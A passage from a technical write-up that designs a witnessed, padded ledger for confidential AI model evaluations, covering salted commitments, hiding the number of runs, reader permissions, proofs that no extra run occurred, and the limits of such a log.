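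This chain relies on the ledger's software to link every real event. An adjudicator who doubts the software can also ask for all the empty entries and check that they really are empty. For a 30-day log with 4,320 entries, that means about 35 MB.

Keeping a second ledger would not help the host, because both key servers check the start entry against the ledger key in the plan and release no keys for an entry in any other ledger. If the host breaks into the ledger and splits it into two versions, honest witnesses cosign only one of them, and the evaluation enclave and the key servers reject entries without enough cosignatures.

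The parties could still agree to abandon a bad evaluation and start again with a new plan and ledger. Witnesses would cosign both ledgers, but the public register of ledger keys would show that the first one opened and never published a closing entry.

### Salted commitments in use

Without a salt, anyone could find the score by hashing all 501 possibilities. The enclave therefore commits to a score of 365 in run 2 like this:

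C = H("result" ‖ plan ‖ 2 ‖ s ‖ 365)

Here "plan" is the hash of the plan and s is a 32-byte salt, which the parties publish with the score. Until then, an outsider testing the guess that the score is 365 would have to try 2^256 possible salts. The label, the plan and the run number prevent a party from copying C into an entry about a different run.

The commitment to the test set is the root of a Merkle tree with one salted prompt in each leaf. The evaluator can open a single prompt by revealing its text, its salt and nine hashes (288 bytes), while the other 499 prompts stay hidden. The start entries repeat the commitments from the plan, which shows that both runs used the same model and the same prompts. The parties choose new salts for each evaluation so that an observer comparing two logs can't tell whether a developer submitted the same model twice.

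If the software chose its own salts, hidden code belonging to one party could try salts until the first byte of the commitment encoded part of a secret, which takes 256 tries on average. Each party therefore sends the enclave a random string along with its decryption key, and the enclave computes every salt from the two strings, the run number and the name of the field. This leaves the code no choice of salt. Neither party knows both strings, so neither can use the salt to guess the score before event 5. Kaptchuk and colleagues' enclave similarly computes its random numbers so that a host cannot replay a step until it gets a favorable outcome.

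A party that loses its salts can no longer open its commitments, and it might claim to have lost them when an opening would be embarrassing. In Cankaya's system, the owner of a logged record fails a challenge if it cannot produce the original or produces one that doesn't match the hash. An evaluation plan should apply the same rule to a party that cannot open its commitments.

### Hiding the number and length of runs

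Salts don't hide how fast the log grows. If a witness sees new entries at 9:00, 9:40, 9:50 and 13:00, it can infer that one run failed after 40 minutes and another took a little over three hours. Someone who knows roughly how long the test is could then estimate how fast the developer's model runs.

With padding, the ledger adds exactly one entry every ten minutes throughout the period fixed in the plan. It writes an event if one is waiting, and otherwise an empty entry of the same size. Kaptchuk and colleagues similarly pad every saved state to a maximum length before encryption. Ten-minute slots give 144 entries a day and 4,320 in 30 days, whether the parties ran the test once or twenty times. An inclusion proof needs at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes, because 4,320 lies between 2^12 and 2^13.

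A shorter interval means less waiting and more storage:

| Interval | Entries per day | Entries in 30 days | Longest inclusion proof | Storage at 8 KB per entry | Shortest time from event 0 to event 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 43,200 | 16 hashes | 354 MB | 6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 4,320 | 13 hashes | 35 MB | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 24 | 720 | 10 hashes | 6 MB | 6 hours |

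The main drawback is that each event has to wait for the next slot. Hour-long slots are tolerable for an evaluation that takes days to negotiate, but a party that wants to run twenty short tests in an afternoon would choose one-minute slots.

The ledger must run for the full 30 days even if the evaluation ends on the second day. If it stopped at event 6, its last checkpoint would show when the work ended. The regular schedule also helps the witnesses, who would notice if a host took the ledger offline for an afternoon.

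Padding protects the parties from witnesses and the public, but not from the host, which launches the enclaves and can watch their power consumption and network traffic.

An abort can leak information, because the parties see it. Hidden test code could crash on purpose if the model gave a certain answer to the first prompt. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per deliberate fault and proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a fault budget and investigate if it is exceeded. In an evaluation the leak can be larger, since the timing of the crash also conveys information. A two-hour run could crash in any of twelve ten-minute slots or finish, and these thirteen outcomes can convey up to 3.7 bits. That is negligible for stealing weights, but enough to report whether the prompts cover a particular topic. The limit on restarts in the plan can serve as the fault budget.

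### Who may read what

| Reader | Can read |
|---|---|
| Developer | The type, run number and time of every event, its own explanations and the score after event 5 |
| Evaluator | The same, with its own explanations in place of the developer's |
| Adjudicator | Every entry, all explanations and, under conditions set in the plan, a score that the parties never released |
| Witnesses and the public | Checkpoints, and any entry that the parties choose to open |

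In CORDE, a user can read every record about their own data, while the provider can read only records addressed to it. The ledger assigns a record its place in both readers' lists in the same step that commits it, so the lists cannot become inconsistent. An evaluation would need three lists, one each for the developer, the evaluator and the adjudicator. If the evaluator's scoring code crashed on prompt 213 because of an odd character, the explanation would reveal something about a secret prompt, so it would go only into the evaluator's and adjudicator's lists. The developer's list would show an abort with an unopened commitment to the reason.

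The adjudicator is the weak point in this arrangement because it can read the most. The ledger should therefore add an entry whenever the adjudicator opens a record and show that entry to both parties.

Outsiders initially see only checkpoints, but many of them want to know the number of runs. The parties can disclose it by opening event 6. If a developer refuses, its customers can draw their own conclusions. To open the event, the parties publish the entry, its salt and at most 13 hashes, which anyone can check against a cosigned checkpoint. Readers then learn that there were two starts and one abort. The hashes come from salted commitments, so they reveal nothing about neighbouring entries. To know that these totals are correct, readers must rely on the ledger's software or on an adjudicator who has opened the whole log and recounted.

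Cankaya's system opens records at random, which can catch repeated misreporting but is of little use for finding one hidden run. If the evaluator's staff score 500 logged answers by hand and misreport 25 of them, an adjudicator who opens 60 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The adjudicator would also see 60 secret prompts that the evaluator expected to keep hidden. To find a hidden run, the adjudicator should open every entry, because opening 100 of 4,320 would turn up a particular entry only 2.3% of the time.

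### Proving that there was no third run

A chronological log makes it easy to show that an entry exists, but to show that one doesn't, the parties have to open every entry or ask the reader to trust a total. CONIKS, a system for looking up other people's encryption keys, solves this with a Merkle prefix tree, in which an entry's index, a string of bits, determines its position. In an example from Stanford lecture slides, Bob's index is 000, so a reader finds his entry by taking the 0 branch three times. If the position for an index is empty, the operator can prove that with a few hashes.

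An evaluation ledger could keep such a tree beside the chronological one and write its root into every slot. The index of a start entry would come from a verifiable random function, the kind of keyed hash that Valsorda uses for email addresses, applied to the plan and the run number. A customer who has the parties' permission asks the ledger for the index of "run 3" under the plan. The ledger returns the index, a proof that it computed the index correctly and a proof that the tree has no entry there. Because the ledger numbers runs consecutively, the absence of run 3 also rules out a fourth run. Someone without permission cannot compute the index, so they cannot check whether a particular evaluation had a third run.

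Lookups in such a tree leak a little about its size, as a message in the 2015 mailing-list thread *Another Take At Public Key Distribution* explains. The proof for a 256-bit index shows, at each level, whether any other entry shares the path to that point and then branches off. In a tree of 1,000 randomly placed entries, these branches are typically empty below about the tenth level, so a few lookups are enough for a rough estimate of the tree's size. CONIKS adds dummy entries so that readers can learn only an upper bound on the real number.

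In the same thread, Perrin (2015) considered an operator that rebuilds the tree in a new random order at every update and also pads it with dummies. The evaluation ledger can use just the padding, which is simpler. If it adds one index per slot, real or dummy, the size of the tree depends only on the date and reveals nothing about the runs. The dummies must look exactly like real entries, which they do if the verifiable random function produces their indexes too.

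The second tree is hardly worth building for a single evaluation with seven events, because the parties can open event 6. It becomes useful when a regulator's ledger holds hundreds of evaluations and a customer has the right to ask about one of them.

### What the log cannot show

The log shows that run 1 ended, but not who ended it. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a flipped bit or faulty software. If the parties dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, they can't deter cheating, but the agreement collapses if they treat every malfunction as a breach. Cankaya suggests testing the system beforehand to learn its usual faults, and agreeing on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends in a finding of error or malice.

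Rehearsals with harmless prompts would establish an evaluation's normal crash rate. If 5% of rehearsal runs crash, three crashes in a row would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times. Such a streak would give the adjudicator a reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't be proof, because a real run may strain the machine more than a rehearsal does.

Investigating an aborted run need not expose its prompts. In Shiina and colleagues' café demonstration, the user reported the leak to the provider with the secret blacked out. A second AI agent inside the enclave then read the saved conversation, found the cause and wrote a report that left out the secret. The system logged this report before the provider received it. A similar agent could examine an aborted run's saved state, but it could find only what had been saved before the enclave stopped. A person would also need to check the agent's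 verdict on a disputed crash.

The log also counts only the runs that need a key from a key server. If the prompts leak, the developer can practise on them on its own machines without creating an entry. If the developer and the evaluator collude, they already hold everything the test needs and can run it in private until they know what to expect. They can also register ten plans with one run each, which brings back the best-of-ten problem across plans instead of within one. Readers could notice this only if the public register named the developer, which would also show everyone how often the developer has its models tested.

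During a ledger outage, no new run can start and no score can be released, because the key arrives only after a confirmed start entry and the score leaves the enclave only after a confirmed release entry. Witnesses add a further risk because they can also be offline. If each of ten witnesses is independently online 95% of the time, at least seven are online 99.9% of the time, but all ten are online only 60% of the time. A run that has already begun can continue during an outage, and the enclave can hold its score until the ledger returns. If the ledger permanently loses its keys, the parties need a new ledger and a new plan. A party that operates the ledger and expects a bad result could destroy it before event 5 and call it an accident, so the two parties should each run some of its nodes.

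A host that colludes with the chip maker defeats the protocol. With a forged attestation report, a fake enclave could obtain one start entry and both keys, then run the test as often as the host likes.

Cankaya expects rival states to reject any single chip vendor for this reason, and points out that three decades of work on nuclear treaty verification have failed to produce mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. Cankaya instead proposes that each side bring its own computers. Both sets receive the same data in an isolated room, run the same calculation and release a verdict only if their results match. The only components both sides must trust are ones they can inspect under a microscope, such as glass fibres that split a light signal in two. This would also remove the need to trust an enclave's report of how often it ran, but it would require guards, inspections and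 duplicate hardware, which few developers and evaluators would accept for an ordinary test.
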